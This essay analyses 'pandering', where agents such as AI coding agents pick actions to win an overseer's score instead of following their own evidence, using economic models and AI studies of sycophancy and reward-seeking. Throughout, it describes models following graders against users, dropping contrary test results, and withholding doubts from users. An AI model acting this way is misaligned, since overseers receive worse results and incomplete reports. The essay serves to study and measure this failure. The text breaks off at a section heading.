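# Agents that choose actions for how overseers will judge them rather than for their results

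## An agent that knows more than its judge

In economics and political science, pandering means choosing an action because a judge will approve of it, even though the chooser's own information supports a different one. Princeton University's *Q&A* (2006) on presidents and public opinion describes a pandering president as one who promotes a policy because it is popular, despite having information that it may not serve the voters. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) describes how a manager who cares about the current share price may ignore better information and do what investors favour. The same problem can arise with AI systems, because developers train them on scores from people or programs that may know less about the task than the system does.

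In each of these cases, an *agent* (a manager, an adviser or an AI system) chooses an *action*, such as a merger, a policy or a change to some code. The *overseer* (a stock market, an employer, a human rater or a grading program) sees the action and judges the agent, which determines the agent's reward. The *result* is how the action turns out, which may become known too late to affect the reward, or never. Before seeing the action, the overseer has a *prior*, a belief about which action is best. The agent has a *private signal*, evidence the overseer lacks about which action is best.

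The delay between action and result matters as much as the private signal. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), summarising research on elected officials, reports that the incentive to pander arises when the public will probably never learn whether a policy was correct. An official who expects voters to see the result before they vote can tolerate some unpopularity until then.

### A choice between two repairs

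Suppose an AI coding agent has to fix a bug, and exactly one of two possible repairs, A and B, works. The overseer, an engineer who will score the agent's choice, thinks there is a 70% chance that A is right. The agent starts with the same belief, but then runs a test that the engineer never sees. The test points to the right repair 80% of the time, whether that is A or B.

How far should the test move the agent? Bayes' rule gives the answer. To find the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has appeared, take the probability that the hypothesis is true *and* the evidence appears, and divide it by the total probability of the evidence appearing. There are four possible combinations here:

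| | Test points to A | Test points to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| B is right | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The test points to B in 38 of every 100 cases, and B is right in 24 of those, so after such a result B is right with probability 0.24/0.38 = 0.63. The agent should then install B, even though it initially thought A was more than twice as likely to be right. When the test points to A, the probability that A is right rises from 0.70 to 0.56/0.62 = 0.90. An agent that follows the test therefore succeeds in 0.56 + 0.24 = 80% of cases, while one that always installs A succeeds in 70%.

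With these priors, a test result pointing to B makes B more probable than A only if the test is more than 70% accurate. If the test were right only 65% of the time, B would have a probability of just 0.44 after such a result, and an agent that sided with its overseer and installed A would be using good judgement.

Suppose the engineer is a *naive overseer*, who scores each repair by the prior and makes no allowance for what the agent might know. A earns 0.7 and B earns 0.3, so an agent that wants the highest score always installs A. This does no harm in the 62% of cases where the test also points to A. In the other 38%, the agent gives up a repair that works 63% of the time for one that works 37% of the time, which accounts for the whole ten-point loss. The agent that follows its signal fixes more bugs but earns an average score of only 0.55, against 0.70 for the agent that always installs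 A.

The engineer may also never notice the loss. The agent always installs A, which works 70% of the time, as the engineer predicted. Even a full record of results would seem to confirm the engineer's prior, because the lost ten percentage points would show up only in comparison with repairs that nobody tried.

A *rational overseer*, who knows the agent's incentives, would instead use an unexpected B to infer what evidence the agent had. The agent would then anticipate that inference, the overseer would anticipate the agent's anticipation, and so on. Economists resolve this regress by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing course alone and the overseer's reading of each action fits what agents actually do. Pandering that fools a naive judge may or may not survive in equilibrium.

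An AI agent may come to behave the same way without working any of this out. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes it, a grader scores every candidate response, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version in which the scores come from a reward model, a second model that stands in for human raters. If the grader scores repairs as the naive engineer does, each round of training makes A a little more likely, even in cases where the test pointed to B.

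### What counts as pandering

An agent panders if, with the same evidence, changing only its belief about how the overseer will judge it moves it from the action that evidence best supports to the one it expects the overseer to score higher. If the test has pointed to B, an agent that believes its score depends on whether the bug goes away installs B. If the same agent believes the engineer will score from the prior, it installs A, the worse repair, even though its evidence hasn't changed.

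Both halves of the definition are needed, because plenty of harmless behaviour responds to the judge. An agent with no reason to prefer either repair can pick the engineer's favourite without expecting a worse result. Python programmers can build a list with an explicit loop or with a one-line form called a comprehension. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used that choice in their experiments in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* because neither style is the correct one. A model that switches style to suit its grader is responding to the grader, which they call reward-seeking, but it has not acted against any evidence about what works.

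Changing *only* an agent's belief about how it will be judged is difficult. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it further on invented documents in which European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions to please them. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. Something similar could happen with the two repairs. An agent that learns its overseer rewards A may reasonably suspect that the overseer has a reason, and so come to think A is more likely to work.

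To address this, they made one copy of the model believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and the user prefers loops, made a second copy believe the reverse, and compared the two. For a choice where one answer is actually right, a simpler control would be to make the grader's preference uninformative, for instance by convincing the agent that somebody set the scoring rule by tossing a coin. If the agent still abandons B for A, it can't be because it took the grader's preference as evidence that A is right.

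### Deference, obedience and flattery

Reasonable deference to an overseer who knows more is the behaviour easiest to mistake for pandering. Suppose the engineer, having heard about the test, still insists on A because of a crash log that the agent cannot read, and suppose such logs point to the right repair 90% of the time, independently of the test. After its own test, the agent's odds were 12 to 7 in favour of B. The log multiplies the odds on A by nine, which makes them 63 to 12 in A's favour, a probability of 0.84. The evidence now supports installing A. If the engineer had only repeated the original opinion more firmly, the agent should have kept its odds the same, because it had already counted that opinion in the 0.7. A deferring agent and a panderer might look almost identical in a transcript, but a grader that favours B would distinguish them, because only the panderer would switch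 to B.

*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to measure sycophantic shifts of belief separately from rational ones. Much apparent approval-seeking in language models may be faulty updating of beliefs. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim backing a wrong option. Claims from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, swayed the models far more often than the user's own stated belief did. The researchers then kept the user's claim and varied only the audience, so that either the user or just a private factual grader would see the answer. The models drifted towards the wrong answer by about the same amount in both conditions.

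That is close to the test for pandering, and it counts against the idea that these models were trying to please the user. But in both conditions the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, so the experiment varied who was watching but not what earned reward. A model that would agree with a grader known to reward agreement could still have passed.

The same study is relevant to remedies for pandering, because a model can resist its users simply by rarely changing its answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and the suggestion was correct on half of the questions. An overseer who wants less pandering would not want the model to become less responsive to credible sources as well.

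An agent that obeys a stated preference must also work out what the overseer asked for. If the engineer requests A because it will be easier to maintain, the goal has changed and A may well be the right repair. But "I think it's A, go ahead" is partly an order and partly a guess about the cause of the bug, and the engineer presumably still wants the bug fixed. The agent can obey openly by installing A and reporting that its test pointed to B, which lets the engineer reconsider. If the agent uses the order as an excuse for an action that it knows will score well but probably fail, it is pandering as well as obeying.

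Models seem to treat an order as settling questions they would otherwise dispute. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed belief moves with the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means that it moves about a fifth as far. Claude Fable 5 scored roughly zero in conversation, but 19 when the user assigned a task that took the doubtful claim for granted. Other developers' leading models scored as high as 70 on such tasks. The study kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user, so politeness about harmless premises does not explain these scores. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studies a related problem in which coding agents keep modifying code that needs no further change, though each edit looks plausible on its own.

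AI researchers usually call this family of behaviour sycophancy, a term that covers much more than pandering. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to agreement with false claims, praise, emotional validation and softened criticism. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, though the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most of these behaviours are ways of talking, whereas an agent panders by choosing actions to win approval from whoever determines its reward, who need not be the person in the conversation.

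An agent that praises the engineer's hunch about A and then installs B is sycophantic without pandering. An agent can also pander when there is no user to flatter, for example by installing A to satisfy an automatic grader. Sycophancy and pandering coincide when the agent's answer is its action and the person reading the answer scores it, as in a chat system that learns from its users' ratings. Botas and colleagues use "pandering" to mean that a model's expressed belief follows the user's stance more than any new evidence justifies. This definition captures partial concessions well. In their example, a subordinate who is nearly certain that a deal will fail tells a hopeful boss that there is still a chance. Because their measure concerns what the model says, it would miss an agent that gives an honest opinion and then does the popular thing.

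### Hacking, error and silence

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring process while neglecting the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that habitually marks difficult tests so that the test program skips them. But the panderer that installs A picks a permitted option without tampering with anything, and the score reflects the overseer's honest opinion of that option.

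Exploiting a grader's defect is hard to distinguish from pandering to its beliefs when the overseer is a crude program. If a grader awards points for editing whichever file the bug report mentions, an agent that edits that file even though its own test points to a different one is doing both, because the defect is the grader's built-in prior. The companion post reports a case that is borderline for a different reason. A user asked a model for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. The model followed the grader against the user's plain wishes, but it had no private signal to suppress, since anyone could see that the answer was wrong, unlike the overseer in the example of the two repairs.

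Agents also fail through simple incompetence. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 small software bugs that no coding agent in its sample had fixed. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 of the 12 cases they failed because they misjudged where or how widely to change the code. In one case, a plotting library doubled the resolution of a figure on reloading it. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure, but an agent patched the display code across four files instead. The agent had no wrong opinion to cater to, so changing its belief about the grader would presumably have made no difference.

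Incompetence is much harder to recognise when somebody has suggested the wrong repair. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest to the two-repair choice under realistic conditions. It adds a confident but mistaken user suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks and leaves the scoring unchanged. The suggestion is phrased as an opinion ("I think the issue is in...") so that the original task still stands. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 90.0% of tasks solved to 75.5%, and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 64.0%. The steepest relative fall was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of command-line tasks.

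When Wu and colleagues had a language model classify the cases of compliance, the most common type was a lack of reasoning, in which the agent accepted the user's diagnosis as fact without examining it. This type made up between 53.5% and 89.3% of cases, depending on the model. An agent that never checks the diagnosis has no evidence that the user is wrong. *XYEval* also does not vary what the agents believe about their scoring, so the drops in its scores combine credulity and obedience with any pandering. Checking helped a great deal in one variant of the experiment. Agents explicitly told to always follow the misleading suggestion still solved 50.2% to 60.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks because they ran tests and corrected themselves.

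Lying, unlike pandering, requires a false statement. An agent that installs A and leaves its test out of the report has not lied, though it has left the engineer worse informed. If the engineer asks whether anything pointed to B and the agent answers no, it has both pandered and lied. In practice, agents that pander may stay silent more often than they lie. On simulated customer-service tasks, Wu and colleagues found that agents recognised the flaw in the user's suggestion in their private reasoning in 92.1% of runs on average. In those runs, the three Gemini models failed to mention it to the user between 23.0% and 33.8% of the time. In 2.1% to 19.0% of compliance cases, the agent voiced its doubts but followed the suggestion anyway. This is candid, but it may still be pandering if the agent complied because of the score it expected.

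### Pandering as a habit

Ordinary usage suggests that sycophancy requires intent. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace "sycophant" to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who made false accusations for personal advantage. They object that researchers now apply the word to models without measuring how people perceive the behaviour. The early literature on AI safety still treated sycophancy as having a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a 2021 description by Cotra of sycophants as people who do whatever makes you "short-term happy". According to Ye and colleagues, more recent work mostly treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and does not assume intent, because researchers usually cannot observe it.

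The definition of pandering requires the agent's action to depend on its belief about the judge, but it does not require a deliberate plan. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on such a belief without stating it, and that its written reasoning often does not match what it then does. An agent panders if it shifts from B to A whenever the engineer is scoring, even if the words "the engineer will like this" never appear in its reasoning.

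A habit with no belief behind it is a harder case, and training can certainly produce one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a developer trains a model to earn reward while penalising it for straying too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

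$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high-reward responses. Training makes any behaviour that correlates with high reward more common, even if the model has no information about why they correlate.

Suppose that before training, an agent whose test has pointed to B installs B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, and that the rewards are the naive engineer's scores, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Training raises the share of A to 36% with $\beta = 2$, 65% with $\beta = 5$ and 93% with $\beta = 10$. The calculation assumes no belief about the engineer, so the scores alone can turn a mostly sound agent into one that nearly always installs the engineer's favourite.

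If this agent has no beliefs about who is judging it, there are none to change, and the test for pandering comes back negative. That seems too lenient, since the overseer's prior still leads the agent to install the wrong repair. The sensible extension is to retrain the agent on the same tasks and evidence while changing what the grader rewards. If rewarding results produces an agent that installs B and rewarding the engineer's opinion produces one that installs A, the habit of installing A is indirect pandering. Højmark and colleagues would not call it reward-seeking, because they reserve that term for models that represent the grader in some way, so a test that only alters a trained model's beliefs could miss it.

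The two kinds of agent behave differently when the overseer changes. Suppose a colleague who favours B replaces the engineer, and the agent knows it. An agent that tracks its judge switches to B, and when its test points to A, it now suppresses that evidence instead. The agent with the habit keeps installing A, which lowers its score. Its behaviour is easier to predict and probably easier to detect, because it does not improve when someone announces that the agent will be judged on results.

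The origin of a habit can also become hard to detect. An agent that always installs A earns the same score whether or not it runs the test, so if tests take any effort, continued training may well teach it to stop running them. It would then have no test result to act against. An observer would see it accept the engineer's diagnosis without checking, as in the most common failure in *XYEval*, and could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it had never learned to check or had learned that checking does not raise its score.

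## Choosing the action the overseer already favours

The naive engineer seems to encourage pandering by scoring repairs from a fixed prior, but agents can also pander to an overseer who considers what they may know. Brandenburger and Polak showed this in a model where the overseer is a stock market. Its investors understand managers' incentives and infer all they can from managers' decisions, but the managers still pander to them.

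### Why a rational market rewards the popular decision

A manager chooses between two investments, and nobody yet knows the facts that determine which will pay better. Investors have a prior about those facts, and the manager also has a private signal. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) summarises the set-up as two states of the world, two noisy signals and two possible decisions. Investors see the decision, work out what it implies about the manager's signal, and set the share price. The manager wants the highest share price at that point, before the investment pays off.

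If investors expect the manager to follow the signal, each decision reveals what the signal was. Investors then have two reasons to think the decision is right if the signal agrees with the prior, but conflicting evidence if it doesn't. The share price is therefore higher after the popular investment, even when investors accept that the manager knows more than they do. Cummins and Nyman (2002), in *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure*, stress that the information behind the unpopular choice hurts the share price because it contradicts what investors already thought, and need not be bad news in itself.

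Investors can't fix this by paying extra for unpopular decisions, because bidding more than the evidence warrants would lose them money on average. They can discount popular decisions, because a pandering manager would have made them anyway. But even when a decision reveals nothing about the signal, investors still have their prior, so the discount can only lower their valuation to what the prior implies. If the prior favours the popular investment strongly enough, the manager still gets a better price by choosing it.

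### The two repairs under a rational engineer

The two-repair example can illustrate the mechanism, though the numbers are not Brandenburger and Polak's. The engineer still believes with 70% confidence that A is the right repair, and the agent's test is still 80% accurate. But the agent's reward is now the probability the engineer assigns to the repair being right after seeing which one the agent installed. The engineer knows how accurate the test is but never sees its result.

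If the engineer expects the agent to follow its test, the engineer will infer the test's result from what the agent installs. The agent earns 0.90 for installing A and 0.63 for installing B, so it does better by installing A even when its test pointed to B.

Suppose the engineer anticipates this and expects the agent to install A whatever the test shows. Installing A then reveals nothing about the test result and earns the agent 0.70. Installing B earns at most 0.63, the engineer's estimate when certain that the test pointed to B. If the engineer expects the agent to pander only some of the time, A earns between 0.70 and 0.90, which is still more than B. In equilibrium, the agent therefore always installs A, and the success rate falls from 80% to 70%, as it did under the naive engineer.

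Pandering raised the agent's average score under the naive engineer but lowers it under a rational one. A rational engineer's estimates are correct on average, so the agent's average score always equals its success rate. An agent that could commit to following its test would average 0.80, while the pandering agent averages 0.70. The agent still panders because, once the test has pointed to B, it can't change what the engineer expects of agents in general.

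### A more accurate test

A more accurate test helps, but it does not make the agent fully honest. With a 90% accurate test, B is right with probability 0.27/0.34 = 0.79 when the test points to it. If the engineer expected the agent to choose A every time, A would earn the agent 0.70, and an unexpected choice of B could earn it 0.79. If the engineer instead expected the agent to follow the test, A would earn the agent 0.95 and B 0.79, so the agent would choose A even when the test pointed to B.

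The best equilibrium for the engineer lies in between. An agent whose test points to A installs A, and an agent whose test points to B installs A with some probability $m$. The more often it does so, the less an A reveals about the test and the lower the score for A. The agent is willing to mix only when both repairs earn the same:

$$\frac{0.63 + 0.07m}{0.66 + 0.34m} = \frac{0.27}{0.34}$$

The solution is $m = 9/17$, so when a 90% accurate test contradicts the engineer, the agent disregards the result 53% of the time. The agent's success rate is 79.4%, slightly lower than an honest agent would achieve with the 80% accurate test.

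| Test accuracy | Success if the agent follows the test | Success under a naive engineer | Success under a rational engineer (best equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 79.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 70% | 97.7% |

With these priors, the rational engineer does no better than the naive one until the test is about 84.5% accurate. Beyond that point, the gap widens quickly. The naive engineer gives B a score of 0.3 however accurate the test is, so improvements in the agent's information are wasted.

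The rational engineer can still end up in the naive engineer's position. Even with the 90% test, always installing A is an equilibrium if an unexpected B would score 0.70 or less. That score depends on what the engineer would infer from seeing B, which never happens in this equilibrium. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, notes in a related model that the usual definition of equilibrium doesn't restrict such beliefs. An engineer who took an unexpected B for a random slip, unrelated to the test, would give it 0.30. Even if the engineer thought there was only a 13% chance that the test had pointed to A, the score would be below 0.70.

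The engineer has no particular reason to trust a surprising choice if the agent cares only about its score, because the agent then has the same incentive to try B whatever its test showed. But if the agent cares even slightly about fixing the bug, it has more to gain from B when the test pointed to B, and the engineer's suspicion becomes hard to defend.

The action an overseer favours can also depend on what agents do. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a firm that can put effort into growing sales or raising its profit margin. A manager who cares about the share price pursues growth when investors watch growth figures, and investors have good reason to watch them when they know the firm is pursuing growth. This feedback can make the firm's real activity swing back and forth without any outside shock.

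### An agent that also wants to be right

Few agents care about nothing except the judgement. A manager may own shares for years, and a developer may reward a coding agent partly on whether the bug stays fixed. Let the agent put weight $w$ on the engineer's estimate and $1-w$ on actually being right, and return to the 80% test. If the engineer expects honesty and the test has pointed to B, installing B is worth 0.63 on both counts. Installing A earns an estimate of 0.90 but works only 37% of the time. Following the test survives as long as

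$$0.63 \ge 0.90w + 0.37(1-w),$$

which holds while $w$ is at most about 0.49. An agent that cares slightly more about being right than about the judgement will therefore follow its test, despite earning a lower score for doing so.

Above the limit, honesty declines gradually. At $w = 0.6$ there is an equilibrium in which the agent ignores 36% of the test results that point to B, and the success rate falls to 76%. With the 90% test, the limit rises to 0.79. With the naive engineer and the 80% test, it is only 0.40, because the naive engineer penalises B more heavily. A rational overseer therefore makes honesty easier to sustain, although with the 80% test it makes no difference to an agent that wants only approval.

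Confidence has a similar effect. *Strategic Information Transmission in the Stock Market and the Firm* (Blanes i Vidal, 2004) includes joint work with Möller on leaders who overestimate their own judgement. Such leaders distort their decisions less, but they also consult others too little. In the two-repair example, an agent that wrongly believed its 80% test to be 90% accurate would keep following it up to $w = 0.68$, even if the engineer knew the true figure. Overconfidence helps here only because the agent's incentives could otherwise lead it to ignore a test it should follow. It would do harm if the test were so inaccurate that the agent should have sided with the engineer.

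### Why more agents need not help

Brandenburger and Polak find that the market's prejudices may prevail even when arbitrarily many privately informed firms face a similar decision. Many managers' decisions may therefore convey too little information, just as one manager's can.

Suppose a thousand agents each face the same choice between A and B. Each runs its own independent test, which is right 80% of the time, and the engineer scores each agent as soon as it acts. The first agent installs A whatever its test shows, so the engineer learns nothing from its choice. The engineer's prior is therefore unchanged when the second agent chooses, so that agent also installs A, as does every agent after it. Together, the thousand test results would show almost certainly which option is better, but the engineer never learns any of them.

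The outcome is less certain if the engineer waits until every agent has acted before scoring any of them. Everyone installing A is still an equilibrium, because a lone agent that installed B would earn 0.63 instead of 0.70. But with four or more agents, everyone following the test is also an equilibrium, because an agent that installed A against its test would expect its honest colleagues' choices to count against it. With three honest colleagues, such an agent would earn 0.626 on average, compared with 0.632 if it followed its test.

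Agents rewarded purely for results can also waste information by copying one another. Suppose the agents act in turn, see what earlier agents installed, and want only to choose the repair that works. The first agent follows its test. If it installs A, the second agent can infer that the first test favoured A. That result and the prior together outweigh a single test result for B, so the second agent installs A whatever its own test shows, as does every agent after it. If the first two agents both install B, later agents copy B. These agents copy because earlier choices are good evidence, not because they want to look able, which is a separate reason to follow a crowd.

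This herd uses the early test results but ignores nearly all of the thousand. The first agent succeeds 80% of the time, the second 86%, and agents late in the queue about 90%. Agents seeking the engineer's approval stay at 70%. The example is consistent with Brandenburger and Polak's general result that firms maximising their share price use information strictly less efficiently than profit-maximising firms that herd.

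Cummins and Nyman reach a more hopeful conclusion about adding agents, in a model loosely based on Brandenburger and Polak's 1996 paper. A client divides money between investment firms that receive a share of the eventual payoff. The loss from pandering is smaller with three or four firms than with two. Cummins and Nyman could not solve the general case, and they warn that product differentiation can leave each firm with only a few close rivals however large the industry is. Unlike Brandenburger and Polak's managers, the firms have a stake in the result, and the client compares all their offers before choosing. Adding agents who want only immediate approval would provide neither protection.

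### Yes men

Brandenburger and Polak's manager knows what investors believe, but an employee often has to guess what a supervisor has found. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) studies firms that rely on subjective evaluation to motivate workers. As Prat describes the model, the worker exerts effort to learn something the firm wants to know. The supervisor receives a separate signal about it, and the worker gets a hint of that signal. The firm cannot observe effort, but it can base the worker's pay on whether the two findings agree. The worker then shades the report towards what the supervisor seems to have found.

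Suppose a worker investigates how long a project will take and finds 10 days. The worker then hears a remark in the corridor suggesting that the supervisor's own investigation found 16. Neither had an earlier view, their investigations are equally accurate, and the remark's error in conveying the supervisor's finding is typically as large as the error in each investigation. The remark is evidence about the project, so the worker's best estimate rises to 12 days. But a worker paid to match the supervisor's finding would report 14, which comes closest to it on average. The first two days of the increase are reasonable deference, and the other two come from the pay scheme.

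A supervisor who knows that workers shade their reports still can't fully reverse the shading, because the supervisor doesn't know what hint the worker picked up. If the worker had simply reported 10, the supervisor could have averaged the two findings and halved the expected squared error of the supervisor's own estimate. The shaded report lets the supervisor reduce that error by only a sixth. Prendergast expects the wish to conform to make decision-making more centralised, since supervisors have less reason to rely on subordinates who echo their views.

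If a worker's pay doesn't depend on the report, the worker has no reason to slant it but also no reason to investigate, and so is fully honest and makes the minimum effort. Prendergast shows that firms may accept this and do without incentive contracts. The hint makes doing so more attractive, because paying the worker for agreeing with the supervisor is a weak motivator when the worker can guess the supervisor's finding. In the example, a worker who skips the investigation can just repeat the hint, and investigating reduces the expected squared gap from the supervisor's finding by only a third.

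Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must choose between effort and truthful reports. They show that optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, can secure both. In the example, the firm could ease the conflict by asking the worker for both numbers, the 10 and the 16, calculating the best forecast of the supervisor's finding itself, and paying according to the accuracy of that forecast. The worker could then tell the truth without lowering their expected pay, but some lies would pay equally well, since other pairs of numbers produce the same forecast of 14. The worker would also have to admit to having heard the remark.

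### Showing the evidence or waiting for the result

Agents in these models cannot prove what they know. If the coding agent could attach an authentic test log, the problem would largely disappear. An agent whose test pointed to A would attach the log and score 0.90. The engineer would therefore take a missing log to mean that the test pointed to B, and would score an undocumented A at 0.37. An agent whose test did point to B would do better to install B and score 0.63. This works only if the engineer knows that the agent ran a test, since otherwise the log might be missing because there was no test. Unsupported assurances do not help, because every agent that installs A would claim that its test pointed to A.

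An action can sometimes serve as evidence when words cannot. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) considers managers who know that a fall in the share price is only temporary mispricing, while investors cannot tell it from lasting decline. The managers take costly real actions to influence investors' beliefs, and apparent short-sightedness may then be economically beneficial. To convince investors, such an action would have to cost more for a manager whose firm really was declining. A coding agent that cares only about its score sends no such signal merely by installing the unpopular repair, because surprising the overseer lowers its score by the same amount whatever its test showed.

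Waiting for the result before scoring the agent would also remove the reason to pander. If results arrive in time only occasionally, the effect is partial, and the earlier threshold applies with $1-w$ as the probability that the result replaces the engineer's estimate. With the 80% test, the agent stays honest if results arrive in time at least 51% of the time.

Liu (2026), in *Motivating Careerists*, reaches a related conclusion about officials who both choose a policy and decide how hard to work on it. Their superior cannot write a contract and can only keep or replace them. The superior always does worst when they see the choice of policy but never its consequences. Rewarding success becomes credible once the consequences are visible, provided that the details of implementation stay hidden, because a superior who could see an official's hard work might keep the official after a failure.

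### Where the wish for approval comes from

Brandenburger and Polak assume that managers care about the current share price. Cummins and Nyman derive a similar concern from competition. In their model, firms share the client's interest in a high payoff, and a monopolist always follows its signal. When a firm has a rival, following an unpopular signal risks losing the client to the rival if it offers what the client already wants. Suppose the client is 70% confident in one investment and each of two firms has a signal that is right 75% of the time. By Cummins and Nyman's formula, a firm whose signal contradicts the client's view still offers the client's favourite 60% of the time.

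A better-informed client can make this worse. When the client is 64% confident in the favourite, the same two firms don't pander, and each firm's offer is right 75% of the time. At 65%, they start to pander, and each offer is right 71.4% of the time. This loss of accuracy outweighs the small improvement in the client's own information.

Blanes i Vidal finds that leaders can pander to their subordinates. A leader picks a project, and a worker then decides whether to put in the effort it needs. Suppose project 1 earns 1 if it is the right choice, project 0 earns 0.7 if it is, and the two are equally likely to be right beforehand. The leader gets a signal that is right 60% of the time, and it points to project 0. If the worker were sure to put in the effort, project 0 would be worth 0.42 and project 1 only 0.40. But a worker who trusts the leader to follow the signal will value project 1 at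 0.60 if the leader picks it, and will be more likely to work on it, so the leader picks project 1. Giving the leader a larger stake in the result would not remove the temptation, because the result depends on what the worker thinks of the decision. Blanes i Vidal and Möller (2007) later show in *When should leaders share information with their subordinates?* that the bias grows with the quality of the information the leader shares, so better information can make an organisation less efficient.

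An adviser can likewise share the overseer's ranking of every project and still misreport it. In an example from Che and colleagues, a board can fund project 1, fund project 2 or do nothing, and the adviser gets no benefit if the board does nothing. Project 1 is worth 1 or 7 and project 2 is worth 4 or 6, with each value equally likely, and only the adviser knows the values. If doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the board, it would accept an honest recommendation of project 1, which would mean that project 1 was worth 7, but refuse an honest recommendation of project 2, because project 2 would then be worth only 5 on average.

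So when project 1 is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4, the adviser recommends project 1 a third of the time, even though it is worse. This raises project 2's average value, when recommended, to exactly 5.2, and the board then accepts it one time in four. The board always accepts project 1 when it is recommended, despite knowing about the distortion. Unlike in Brandenburger and Polak's model, the adviser panders towards the project with the lower average value beforehand. A board that somehow forced the adviser to be honest would never fund project 2, because a recommendation of project 2 is believable only if the adviser panders.

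### More than two options

An agent with only two actions can go along with the overseer's prior or against it, but it can't exaggerate. That limitation matters most when agents compete. Lagerlöf and Heidhues (2002), in *Hiding Information in Electoral Competition*, find that two candidates with separate private signals have a strong incentive to bias their platforms towards what voters already believe. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) shows that candidates may instead overreact to their private information when they can choose from more than the two policies in the earlier model.

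Suppose voters expect that no change in spending is needed, and each of two candidates has a private estimate of the right change that is as uncertain as the voters' expectation. A candidate who knows only one estimate should propose half of it, so estimates of 6 and 4 lead to honest platforms of 3 and 2. Voters who can infer both estimates have more evidence than either candidate, and their best figure is the sum divided by three, or 3.33. They prefer the platform of 3 because it is closer to that figure, so each candidate has a reason to propose a larger change than their own evidence supports.

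A wider range of choices does not by itself reverse pandering. *Information Aggregation* (2020) models firms whose investment can be large or small, and finds that managers who maximise the share price give too much weight to the market's information. Their investment fluctuates too much, and expected dividends fall even though share prices are higher on average. An overseer who sees many agents' choices together may therefore need to watch for exaggeration as well as conformity.

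## Sacrificing real value to improve measured results

In Brandenburger and Polak's model, investors see which investment a manager picks but not what the manager knows. In Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), managers know no more about their firm's prospects than investors do, but they can take actions that investors can't see. They use these hidden actions to raise current earnings at the expense of later ones, even though investors expect it and correct for it. Economists call this *signal jamming*.

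### Borrowing from next year

A firm's *natural earnings* are what it would earn if nobody manipulated the figures. They have a lasting part, which undergoes small changes each year that carry over into later years, and a temporary part, such as income from a one-off order, which doesn't affect the next year's earnings. Neither managers nor investors can separate the two, so a good year may mean that the firm has become more valuable or just that it was lucky.

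The manager can secretly add an amount $b$ to this year's earnings by giving up $c(b)$ of next year's. Stein calls this borrowing, though there is no lender. For example, the firm might spend less time looking after its clients, or charge prices that bring in more money now but drive customers away later. Investors can't easily tell such choices from ordinary changes in costs and demand. Cancelling a new factory would not work as well, because investors can see whether the firm builds it.

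When the manager borrows from next year's earnings, the firm first gives up projects that would have earned only the discount rate $r$, the annual return that shareholders require. As the manager borrows more, the firm has to give up better projects. The marginal cost $c'(b)$, the amount by which the last dollar borrowed reduces next year's earnings, therefore starts at $1+r$ and rises, so the firm is worth most when the manager borrows nothing.

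Investors see only reported earnings in each year $t$:

$$e_t = e^n_t + b_t - c(b_{t-1})$$

Here $e^n_t$ is natural earnings, $b_t$ is this year's borrowing and $c(b_{t-1})$ is the cost of last year's. Investors infer natural earnings by adjusting for the borrowing they expect, then forecast future earnings from a weighted average of past ones. The weight on the latest year is $\alpha_0 = \sqrt{k + k^2/4} - k/2$, where $k$ is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the temporary ones. This weight is 0.2 when $k$ is 0.05 and 0.62 when $k$ is 1.

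An extra dollar of reported earnings therefore raises the forecast for every future year by $\alpha_0$, which adds $\alpha_0/r$ to the firm's market value. With $\alpha_0 = 0.2$ and a discount rate $r$ of 10%, each extra dollar reported adds two dollars to market value.

### The manager's choice

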